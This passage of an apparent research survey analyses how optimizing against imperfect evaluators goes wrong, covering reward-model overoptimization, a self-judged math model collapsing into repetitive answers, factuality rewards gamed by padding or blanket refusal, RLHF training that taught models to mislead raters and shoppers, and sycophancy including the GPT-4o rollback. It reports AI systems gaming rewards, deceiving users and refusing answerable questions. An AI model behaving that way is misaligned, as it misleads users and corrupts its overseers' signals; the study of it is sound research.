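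Measuring accuracy on the policy's own answers helps, but those answers change during training. Suppose the evaluator's only mistake is to give its highest score to a kind of false answer that makes up one in 1,000 of the policy's outputs. The evaluator is then 99.9% accurate. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to each question and the one with the highest score is kept. The chance that at least one of the n answers is of this false kind is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

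| Answers to choose from (n) | Chance of picking the false kind |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

The evaluator is the same in every row. If it makes any errors on the starting outputs, however few, a policy can still produce almost nothing but falsehoods unless something limits the optimization pressure, meaning how hard the selection or training pushes.

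### Measuring how far training pushes

Researchers often measure optimization pressure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, they sample outputs from the trained policy, divide each output's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the original policy, and average the logarithms of these ratios. KL is zero if the policy hasn't changed. For best-of-n sampling, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

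Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more labels than people could provide, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels, optimised a policy against a proxy, and scored the result with the gold model. Both scores rose at first, but then the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising.

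Two formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score over the original policy, and d is the square root of KL. α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. A larger α means a larger gain from optimization, and a larger β means the proxy's errors reduce the gain sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula probably doesn't hold very close to d = 0. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

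Gao and colleagues attribute α and β to different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for favorable noise, so the true score rises by less than the proxy score. But it is still expected to rise, so this kind of noise cannot explain a fall. They think the fall happens mostly because the policy's outputs become unlike the outputs the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

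In these experiments, better evaluators trained better policies. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons led to higher gold scores. There was also weak evidence that proxies with the same error on held-out data held up equally well under optimization, regardless of how they reached that error. This seems to conflict with the results from the twelve judges. A likely reason is that Gao's proxies all came from the same family of models and learned from the same gold model, so they may have made similar kinds of mistakes in different amounts. The twelve judges came from several developers, so their mistakes could differ in kind.

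Later work extends the curves to other methods and newer models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on ranked pairs without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the possible gain depends on the amount of data behind the evaluator. In a simplified model, they prove that

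gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true scores among the original policy's answers, K is the KL allowed, M is the number of comparisons in the evaluator's training data, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given question. The idea is that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and knowing about those responses cannot do more than identify the best of them. The best of n draws from a normal distribution is only about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average.

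The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If 2pM is 1,000, the evaluator's data can support a gain of at most about 3.7σ, and 1,000 times as many comparisons would raise that maximum to 5.3σ. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), pushing the policy further cannot raise the limit, and it increases the harm that the evaluator's mistakes can do.

Aouad and colleagues checked the slow growth with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The predicted curve fitted well (R² between 0.97 and 0.99), and only slightly less well when noise changed a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in some cases, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the curve's exact shape. The researchers selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy. Like Gao and colleagues, they measured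 agreement with a reward model, not truth.

### Trying again until the evaluator accepts

A simpler form of optimization pressure uses yes-or-no verdicts. The policy answers a question and, if the evaluator rejects the answer, generates another. Developers can add the accepted answers to a training set or show them to users. With a perfect evaluator, more attempts can only help, but when the evaluator makes errors, the chance that an accepted answer is true depends on the question and the evaluator's error rates, not on the number of earlier attempts.

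Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the policy's answers are true 50% of the time on the easy ones and 1% of the time on the hard ones. Suppose also that the evaluator accepts 95% of true answers and 5% of false ones, and that its errors are random. An accepted answer is then true 95% of the time on an easy question, but only 16% of the time on a hard one.

| Attempts allowed | Questions with a true accepted answer | Questions with a false accepted answer |
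|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 4% |
| 5 | 48% | 13% |
| 20 | 53% | 32% |
| No limit | 56% | 44% |

The evaluator accepts an answer to most of the easy questions within the first few attempts. After that, nearly all the newly accepted answers are to hard questions, and most of them are false. Going from five attempts to twenty adds 5 points of true answers and 19 points of false ones. If a false answer does more harm than a missing one, the developers should stop early, even if they have enough compute to continue.

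This also limits how far extra attempts can make up for a weak model. A stronger model that answers 60% of these questions correctly on the first attempt does better than the weaker model does with unlimited attempts. These numbers would change if the evaluator repeated the same errors across attempts. More attempts are safe on a question where the evaluator rejects every false answer, but if it always accepts the policy's most common misconception, the policy will usually fail on that question within a few attempts.

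As with filtering, the FPR matters far more here than the TPR. Overall accuracy counts both kinds of mistake, so the more accurate evaluator can be the worse choice.

### A late collapse in grade-school mathematics

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, show that an evaluator can look good until optimizing against it exposes its errors. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, without using the answer key. The same model served as the evaluator. It received each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "yes".

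When Rentschler and Roberts had a model judge its own work during training, its accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost as fast as in training with the true answers. With further training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, so a shorter run would have made the model look like an adequate judge. The solutions had become formulaic, and many repeated the final answer over and over or included claims that it was the only logical conclusion. The judge gave such text a high probability of being correct.

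In a comparison of several separate judges with fixed weights, most led to fairly similar accuracy, and the choice of model to train mattered more than the choice of judge. But with two of the judges, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, accuracy peaked and then declined. A comparison that ended before the peak would not have shown this decline. The twelve judges in Plesner's study might likewise rank differently after longer training.

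Rentschler and Roberts averaged the rewards from the model itself and three other judges, but this didn't prevent the collapse. The reward became smoother, but the policy still found patterns that most of the judges scored highly. Stopping early avoids the collapse, but developers need some known correct answers to tell when to stop, because the reward keeps rising during the collapse.

Showing the judge a small number of correct answers during training also helped. In one run, Rentschler and Roberts added the correct answer to the judge's instructions for 10% of the problems, and accuracy remained stable. With 1%, it declined only slightly. They suggest that these problems anchor what the judge treats as correct.

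The form of the reward may also explain why so few true answers were enough. Suppose an empty phrase raises the judge's probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 on ordinary problems. Because the reward is the logarithm of that probability, it rises by only about 0.10. On a problem where the judge can tell that the answer is wrong, the probability might be 1 in 10,000, which gives a reward of about −9.2. If just 1% of problems carry that penalty, it nearly cancels the average gain from the phrase. Rentschler and Roberts also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the large penalties kept their full size. With rewards of 1 and 0, or with the usual division, true answers on 1% of the problems might have much less effect.

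## What happened when models were trained on factuality scores?

Rentschler and Roberts could detect the collapse because grade-school mathematics has an answer key. Biographies and explanations have none, so researchers who train models to write them accurately rely on claim-checking pipelines such as FActScore, both to supply the reward and to measure the result. According to Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Tian and colleagues (2023) used FActScore to rank a model's own answers, then trained the model on the ranked pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. FLAME (2024) first sorts instructions by whether they ask for facts. For those that do, it fine-tunes the model on the model's own answers, because imitating facts the model doesn't know can teach it to make things up. It then applies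 DPO, ranking answers to factual instructions by the share of their claims that the evidence supports and other answers by how well they follow the instruction.

### Turning many verdicts into one reward

A claim-checking pipeline gives a verdict on each claim, but reinforcement learning needs one number for the whole answer. The obvious choice is precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. A model can raise its precision by learning to avoid falsehoods, but also by saying less.

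*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces KLCF, a method meant to prevent the second outcome. Before training, KLCF samples eight answers to each question from the base model, extracts the claims, and checks them against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and trivia, become a checklist of about 11 facts per question. The supported and refuted claims are also used to train a reward model that scores a claim without looking anything up. During training, half of the factual reward is this model's average score for the claims in an answer. The other half depends on how many checklist facts the answer covers and how many it gets wrong. Smaller terms reward readable answers of a reasonable length.

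The reward model is a mediocre truth evaluator. It was right 82% to 83% of the time on test sets with equal numbers of supported and refuted claims, which implies a J of about 0.65. Training with it still raised the factuality scores, as the table shows for Qwen2.5-14B. Recall is the number of supported claims in an answer divided by 32, capped at 1. The last column shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's on another set of questions.

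| Factual reward | FActScore | Precision (LongWiki) | Recall (LongWiki) | Preferred by GPT-4.1 (LongFact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.8% | 0.44 | 0.66 | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.42 | 0.68 | 95% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 0.72 | 0.37 | 37% |
| Both | 61.2% | 0.55 | 0.68 | 95% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone gave the highest precision, but the model's answers lost almost half of their supported claims. Adding the checklist restored the detail but lowered precision somewhat.

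The improvement from 46.8% to 61.2% probably overstates what the factual reward achieved. The starting point was a base model with no instruction training, answering from ten examples. The instruction-tuned version of the same model already scores 61.1%, and KLCF raised that to 65.0%. A single language model, checking claims against a single Wikipedia index, also produced both the labels for the reward model and the FActScore results. If it makes the same mistake in both places, a policy that learned the mistake would appear more factual.

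Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, run the checking pipeline during training. They sped up VeriScore, which searches the web for evidence, from two minutes per answer to under five seconds. If S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, their reward is

S/(1 + T) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's answer, otherwise 0)

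The first term is close to precision, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep answers relevant and helpful. In the main version, λ is 0 and μ is 0.1, so the detail term has no effect. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on six sets of questions that need long answers. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the average number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 29.0. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers 54.4% of the time. Almost half of the gain in precision, 10.9 points, came before reinforcement learning. In that earlier stage, the original model wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 questions, and they fine-tuned it on the answer to each question that VeriScore rated most precise.

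When Chen and colleagues removed the judge's term from the reward, precision rose slightly, to 69.7%, but GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers only 43.5% of the time. When the detail term replaced the judge's, precision reached 74.5% and the number of supported claims reached 38.3, but GPT-4o preferred the model's answers only 36.9% of the time. Both factual measures improved because the model added true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

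No person checked the factual gains. Chen and colleagues evaluated the trained model with the original VeriScore, which follows the same procedure as the fast version but uses different language models. They acknowledge that the trained model may have adapted to VeriScore's quirks.

They also compared two existing reasoning models, whose reinforcement learning mostly used mathematics and code, with similar models that don't reason at length. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.7% precision, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B averaged 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B. These models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but it is a reason to doubt that training against reliable checks in mathematics will by itself make a model more accurate about people and events.

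### Right about every claim, wrong about the answer

Suppose a model writes a short biography with five claims, and the evaluator correctly finds support for all of them. The first term of Chen and colleagues' reward is 5/6, or 0.83. If the model adds fifteen true statements about the person's profession in general, the term rises by 0.12 to 20/21, or 0.95, although the reader learns nothing more about the person. The evaluator has judged all twenty claims correctly, so its J is 1. The judge's bonus is only 0.1, so the padding increases the reward even if the answer loses the whole bonus.

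Padding can also reduce how much falsehoods lower the score. A biography with five supported claims and five false ones scores 5/11, or 0.45. Adding fifteen true but irrelevant claims raises the score to 20/26, or 0.77, even though all five false claims remain.

The formula also determines which claims are worth adding. Let p be the chance that the evaluator will accept a new claim. Adding the claim changes the expected score from S/(1 + T) to (S + p)/(2 + T), which is an increase only if

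p > S/(1 + T)

so a claim has to be more likely to pass than the answer's current score. At a score of 0.83, a detail about the person's life with a 70% chance of passing lowers the expected reward, while a general fact that is almost certain to pass raises it. As the score approaches 1, only the safest claims are worth making. The evaluator's errors on obscure people probably push in the same direction, because they make true details about those people less likely to pass.

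Amatya and colleagues give an example from a model they trained with this reward but without the judge's term. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it might not have any information about him, explained what garden designers do, and named some famous ones. The factual part of the reward for this answer was 0.93. If the model had said only that it didn't know, the answer would have contained no claims and scored 0.

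### An independent test of five methods

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five such methods. They tested FLAME and the method from Chen and colleagues, which they call FactGRPO, but not KLCF. The other three were:

- FactAlign, which labels individual sentences as well as whole answers as desirable or undesirable;
- KnowRL, which rewards correct short answers, refusals, and supported facts in the model's reasoning;
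- FAITH, which estimates whether the model knows the answer to a question and writes the estimate into the prompt.

Amatya and colleagues first tried to repeat the results of five papers, using each paper's own models and measures, and none reproduced in full. FLAME improved factuality, but they could not reproduce its published claim of no loss in helpfulness. A judge preferred its answers to those of a model trained the usual way only 37.7% of the time, compared with the published 51.2%. FactAlign's released model scored 2.7 points higher than the model it started from, but a version they trained themselves, without some of the original data, scored 2.6 points lower than its own starting model.

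KnowRL's accuracy gain was reproduced, but it meant little because the model answered far fewer questions after training. On 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the released model was correct on 5.7% of the questions it answered, up from 2.0% before training. However, it declined 93% of the questions, up from 10%, and its number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

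Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with all five methods and compared the results on the same questions. In the table, "false" means the model attempted the question and got it wrong. The last two columns show the precision of long answers, measured by VeriScore.

| Method | TruthfulQA, correct | SimpleQA, correct | SimpleQA, false | Biographies, precision | Other factual instructions, precision |
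|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.6% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 35.1% | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 3.2% | 11.7% | 33.8% | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 3.2% | 15.5% | 34.3% | 59.8% |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 3.2% | 14.6% | 28.1% | 58.2% |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 5.2% | 53.4% | 34.2% | 62.4% |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 4.9% | 95.1% | 37.4% | 10.1% |

No method was significantly better overall than the untrained model. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, but its biographies averaged about three words and 0.4 supported claims. FactGRPO improved slightly but significantly on biographies, from 0.325 to 0.342, on a measure that combines precision with the number of supported claims and ignores irrelevant claims. That gain is no longer significant if a complete answer is defined as 23 claims instead of 20.

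FactGRPO gave more correct answers on SimpleQA only because it guessed far more often, and its false answers more than tripled. The factuality reward didn't cause this, because the model was already guessing as much after the supervised fine-tuning that came before reinforcement learning. In general, the final stage of training, which uses the factuality rewards and ranked pairs, had very little effect, changing accuracy on short questions by less than one point and precision on long answers by less than three.

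These results are weaker evidence against FactGRPO than they look. Amatya and colleagues trained a model with it for 400 steps, 11% of the published number, and updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The reward barely changed. They acknowledge that the run shows only the effect of a tenth of the training and doesn't establish what the method can do. They also ran each method only once, on a fairly small model, and had to replace several components that the original researchers never released.

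But the shorter reinforcement learning can't explain the whole difference. Chen and colleagues reported that supervised fine-tuning alone raised precision on biographies by 10.6 points. Amatya and colleagues used the released data for this stage and found a gain of 0.2 points. The two groups also reported different precision on biographies for the untrained model, 25.9% in one paper and about 35% in the other. This gap is almost half as large as the total gain of 21.2 points that Chen and colleagues reported on this test. It must come from the choice of questions or the details of the scoring, since neither group had trained the model yet.

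Amatya and colleagues contacted the developers of all five methods about discrepancies between the papers and the released material. Only the FAITH developers had replied by publication. They supplied missing data for a final stage that corrects answers using retrieved documents, but confirmed that they had lost the stage's configuration for this model. The reproduction therefore omits that stage, although the published gains were about ten points with it and 1.2 without it.

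Only Chen and colleagues have tested their full training procedure, and they measured its success with the same kind of score that they trained on. Another group couldn't easily reproduce the gains with less training, but that doesn't rule out the original gains.

### What the score was measuring

Amatya and colleagues also used a language model to identify claims that were irrelevant to the question. For every method that wrote long answers, removing these claims lowered measured precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on the other instructions. The true effect is probably smaller, because when two members of the team checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 99% of the decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of the decisions to remove one.

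They found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, showed that the reward increases with the number of such claims, and described this as reward hacking. The formula does reward padding, but their figures don't show that training caused it. FactGRPO's share is the lowest among the methods that write long answers, and the highest is 46%. Removing irrelevant claims also lowered precision on biographies more for the untrained model (6.8 points) than for FactGRPO (4.1 points). On the other instructions, it lowered precision more for FactGRPO (15.3 points) than for the untrained model (12.7 points). Chen and colleagues provide better evidence that training can teach a model to pad, because their model became less helpful when they removed the judge's term and trained for the full length.

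The hand-checked sample also gives an idea of VeriScore's error rates. Where the two annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances and 65% of its rejections. VeriScore accepts about 43% of the claims in the untrained model's biographies. If the sample's percentages apply to those claims, VeriScore's TPR is about 0.68 and its FPR about 0.03. These are rough estimates from 203 claims, and the annotators judged whether the evidence supported a claim, not whether the claim was true.

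The choice of evidence affected the scores more than the training method did. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points. FactGRPO, which had scored slightly below the untrained model, now scored significantly above it. Whether FactGRPO appeared to improve on the untrained model therefore depended on which imperfect evaluator they used.

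Other details of the scoring matter too. When run twice on the same answer, VeriScore extracted exactly the same claims less than half the time. The treatment of answers with no claims also affects the results. On the factual instructions, FAITH's precision is 10% if those answers count as zero and 78% if they are left out.

### When it pays to say "I don't know"

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026; not the Wei and Yang who developed SAFE) make the choice between answering and abstaining an explicit part of the reward. They use GRPO to train a model on short questions, and a second language model compares each answer with a reference answer. The model being trained earns +1 for an accepted answer, −1 for a rejected one, and 0 for "I don't know".

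Most of the results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with web pages. After training, the share of false answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and the share of correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Without the web pages, false answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, but correct answers also fell slightly, from 40.1% to 38.7%. The model was more truthful in that setting because it declined to answer more questions. Two other judges gave similar results, so the improvement isn't specific to one judge.

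The reward for declining had a large effect on the outcome. When Wei and colleagues gave −1 for "I don't know" as well as for a false answer, the model almost stopped declining. Correct answers then reached 60.3%, but 39.5% of answers were false. Intermediate values gave intermediate results, again with web pages:

| Reward for "I don't know" | Correct | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
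| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Mistakes by the evaluator have a similar effect to changing this reward. Suppose the policy has a chance p of being right about a question. The evaluator then accepts its answer with probability

FPR + J · p

and the expected reward is this probability minus the probability of rejection. Answering therefore beats declining when the evaluator would accept the answer more than half the time, which means

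p > (0.5 − FPR) / J

With a perfect evaluator, the policy should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A more lenient evaluator (TPR 0.9, FPR 0.2) lowers this threshold to 0.3/0.7, or 43%, so the policy does better on average by guessing on some questions where it is more likely to be wrong than right. A stricter one (TPR 0.8, FPR 0.05) raises the threshold to 0.45/0.75, or 60%, so the policy does better by declining some questions it would probably get right.

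These shifts occur even if every error is random, and more samples don't remove them. True answers still earn more than false ones if J is positive, but "I don't know" earns a fixed reward, so any change in the average reward for answering changes how answering compares with declining. Subtracting the group's average doesn't help, because answering and declining are compared within the group.

The threshold also depends on the rewards. KnowRL gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a false one and +1 for a refusal, so answering earns a higher average reward than refusing only when the evaluator would accept the answer more than two thirds of the time. Each percentage in the table is the chance of being right above which answering earns more than refusing on average.

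| TPR | FPR | Rewards +1, 0, −1 | Rewards +2, +1, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 43% | 67% |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 60% | 82% |
| 0.45 | 0.00 | never | never |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | always | 29% |

The evaluator in the fourth row never accepts a falsehood, and developers might well choose it for filtering. But it rejects more than half of all true answers, so a policy scores highest by declining every question under either set of rewards. Something similar may have happened when Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with a rule-based checker. The trained model answered 3.6% of questions, all incorrectly, and declined the rest. They don't report the checker's error rates, but the formula predicts that the model would learn to decline if the checker rejected at least half of the correct answers, as some rule-based checkers do.

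Whether a policy learns the behaviour with the highest reward depends on the rest of its training. Amatya and colleagues saw KnowRL end up refusing 97% to 100% of questions in four runs. A fifth run, which used the published learning rate and began with a round of supervised fine-tuning, refused only 0.2%. Its average reward was about −0.64, lower than it would have received for refusing every question. The supervised round had probably made refusals too rare for GRPO to reinforce. In another test, this kind of fine-tuning cut refusals from 22.7% to 3.7%.

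Developers who know the evaluator's error rates can restore the intended 50% threshold by adjusting the reward for "I don't know". If accepted answers get +1 and rejected answers get −1, the reward for "I don't know" should be TPR + FPR − 1, which is +0.10 for the lenient evaluator above and −0.15 for the strict one. But a single value works only if the error rates are the same for all questions. If the evaluator rejects more true answers on obscure topics, the policy will still learn to decline questions it could have answered correctly on those topics.

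## What happens when a model can learn to convince the evaluator?

Correcting the reward for "I don't know" works only while the evaluator's error rates stay the same. Those rates may change because the policy controls how it presents its answers. A person who would reject a false answer on its own may accept it when it comes with reasons, quotations and figures.

Suppose a human rater accepts 80% of true answers, 20% of falsehoods stated without an argument, and 70% of falsehoods that come with a plausible argument. As with the confidently worded falsehoods considered earlier, training makes falsehoods with arguments more common. If their share of all falsehoods rises from 10% to 90%, the FPR rises from 25% to 65% and J falls from 0.55 to 0.15. J measured before training would then be more than three times its value afterward.

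True answers still earn more than any falsehood in this example, so training favours the truth on questions where the policy can find it. On other questions, the policy can only give a false answer with or without a supporting argument, and it learns to include the argument. Persuasion should therefore spread most where the policy lacks the knowledge or information to answer correctly.

### Raters with three minutes

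Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training a language model changes the error rates of its human evaluators. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a reward model to predict human judgements and then training the language model to score well on it. The researchers chose two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, the language model answered two-option questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choices. In the second, it wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a difficult coding benchmark.

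For the reading questions, they trained Llama-2-7B against two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two models. For the programs, they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

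They then paid people to judge outputs from before and after training, with a bonus for correct verdicts. The 35 people who rated the reading answers had three minutes per answer, and the ten programmers had ten minutes. The FPR in the table covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Raters' FPR |
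|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies' real correctness barely increased. The raters were poor truth evaluators from the start and became worse. If about half of the reading answers were correct, J equals one minus twice the error rate. It then fell from about 0.14 to −0.17 in the first row, where the raters ended up approving wrong answers more often than right ones, and from about 0.18 to 0.04 in the second.

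The programmers spent slightly longer on each program written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540), so carelessness doesn't explain this. The policies never received a verdict from these raters. They learned to satisfy substitutes for human judgement, and what they learned also convinced people. According to the raters' comments, the trained policies argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their wrong programs were also harder to read.

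As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies with a reward for matching the correct answers. Correctness then improved, and the raters' false positive rate rose much less.

### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll wanted to build on this work but found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before passing it to the policy. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it rated 86% to 88% of the examples as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the options and the policy's argument, without any of the story. A table in the original paper's appendix lists these inputs, but the paper doesn't discuss the story's omission.

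The policy therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't detect whether it had. With the original setup, Chandna and colleagues also saw the reward rise while accuracy fell slightly. The trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, let it reason before answering, and gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains most of the failure to improve, while the earlier slight decline probably came from the older model or the way it was prompted.

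In a LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers replied that many developers shorten texts in this way. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source. Many real raters are in that position, but a reward model that can't consult the story has little basis for telling true answers from false ones, so its J was probably close to zero. The reading results are therefore good evidence of what happens when the evaluator can't check an answer, but weak evidence about a mostly accurate evaluator.

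The failed replication is also limited, since it covers only one of the three settings and includes no human raters. In the corrected run, 28% of the answers were still wrong, and people may have found them more convincing than the wrong answers the model gave before training. A model can become more truthful on average while its remaining false answers become harder to detect.

The programming result is less affected because the training reward came from real tests, so it contained some information about correctness. The software did cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limit programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these flaws accounted for most of the effect on programmers.

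### A shopper who sees only the price

Later work confirms that a model makes more false claims when it is trained to satisfy people who can't check them. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied models that act as shopping assistants. The user wants a product with a particular feature but can see only the price. The assistant may have information that the cheapest product has the feature, information that it doesn't, or no information either way. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature, before and after training for immediate user satisfaction.

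| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the assistant was about seven times as likely to say the product had the feature when it did as when it didn't. After training, it was only 1.4 times as likely, so a user could learn very little from the claim. The assistant made false claims even when it knew the truth, because the truth disappointed the user and a false claim earned more reward. Liang and colleagues also estimated the assistant's beliefs and found that these changed less than its claims did.

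### Agreement with the user

People also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. If a user writes, "The Berlin Wall fell in 1991, didn't it?", a "yes" may please them more than a correction. Researchers call a model's tendency to give such answers sycophancy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing preference data in which answers were more likely to be preferred if they matched the user's views.

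This is a systematic error, because it follows a feature that the policy can recognise and reproduce on any topic. A rater can make this error and still have high overall accuracy. If users are right nine times out of ten, a rater who accepts every answer that agrees with the user and rejects all others is right 90% of the time. On questions where the user is wrong, the same rater accepts every falsehood that agrees with the user and rejects every correction, so J is −1 on those questions. Adding more raters doesn't solve the problem if they share the preference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that working conditions can similarly bias many raters in the same direction, so checking whether raters agree won't reveal the bias.

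Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this bias grows during training. They consider an ideal policy that gains as much reward as possible while paying a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Its probability of giving an answer is then proportional to

starting probability × e^(b × reward)

where b measures optimization pressure. Suppose a user states a falsehood, the policy agrees with it 30% of the time before training, and agreeing earns 0.1 more than correcting. The share of agreeing answers rises to 54% at b = 10, 76% at b = 20 and 96% at b = 40. A small bias in the reward can therefore become a large one in the policy. The effect is weaker if the policy almost always corrects the user to begin with, because there are few agreeing answers to reinforce.

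Under weak pressure, training favors the kind of answer with the higher average reward, but under strong pressure a few answers with very high rewards can reverse this. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while 99% of agreeing answers get 0 and the other 1% get 3. The average reward is then 1 for corrections and 0.03 for agreeing answers. Training at b = 1 cuts the odds of agreement by more than half, but training at b = 3 multiplies them by about four. A developer who checked only the averages would wrongly expect training at b = 3 to reduce sycophancy.

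In their own experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement and that this gap predicted whether sycophancy would increase.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, too sycophantic. The update reached all users on 25 April 2025. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

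The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It hasn't published how much weight each signal had, but a simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores correcting the user 1 point higher than agreeing, while user ratings score agreeing 3 points higher. The combined reward then favours correcting the user if user ratings have less than a quarter of the total weight, and agreeing if they have more.

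OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. None of the release checks evaluated sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impressions against the positive results. It launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial couldn't have served as an independent audit because it relied on users' approval, which the training had also rewarded. If training teaches a model to please users, the model will look better on a test of whether users are pleased.

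The case is limited as evidence about truth evaluators in two ways. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effect of user ratings from the effects of other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI also described flattery and bad emotional support but didn't measure whether the model made more false statements. Chandna and colleagues, who are sceptical of the experiment with time-limited raters, accept that optimising for user feedback has misled people in real products, but they distinguish user feedback from annotator feedback.

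### A lie detector that helps the labellers

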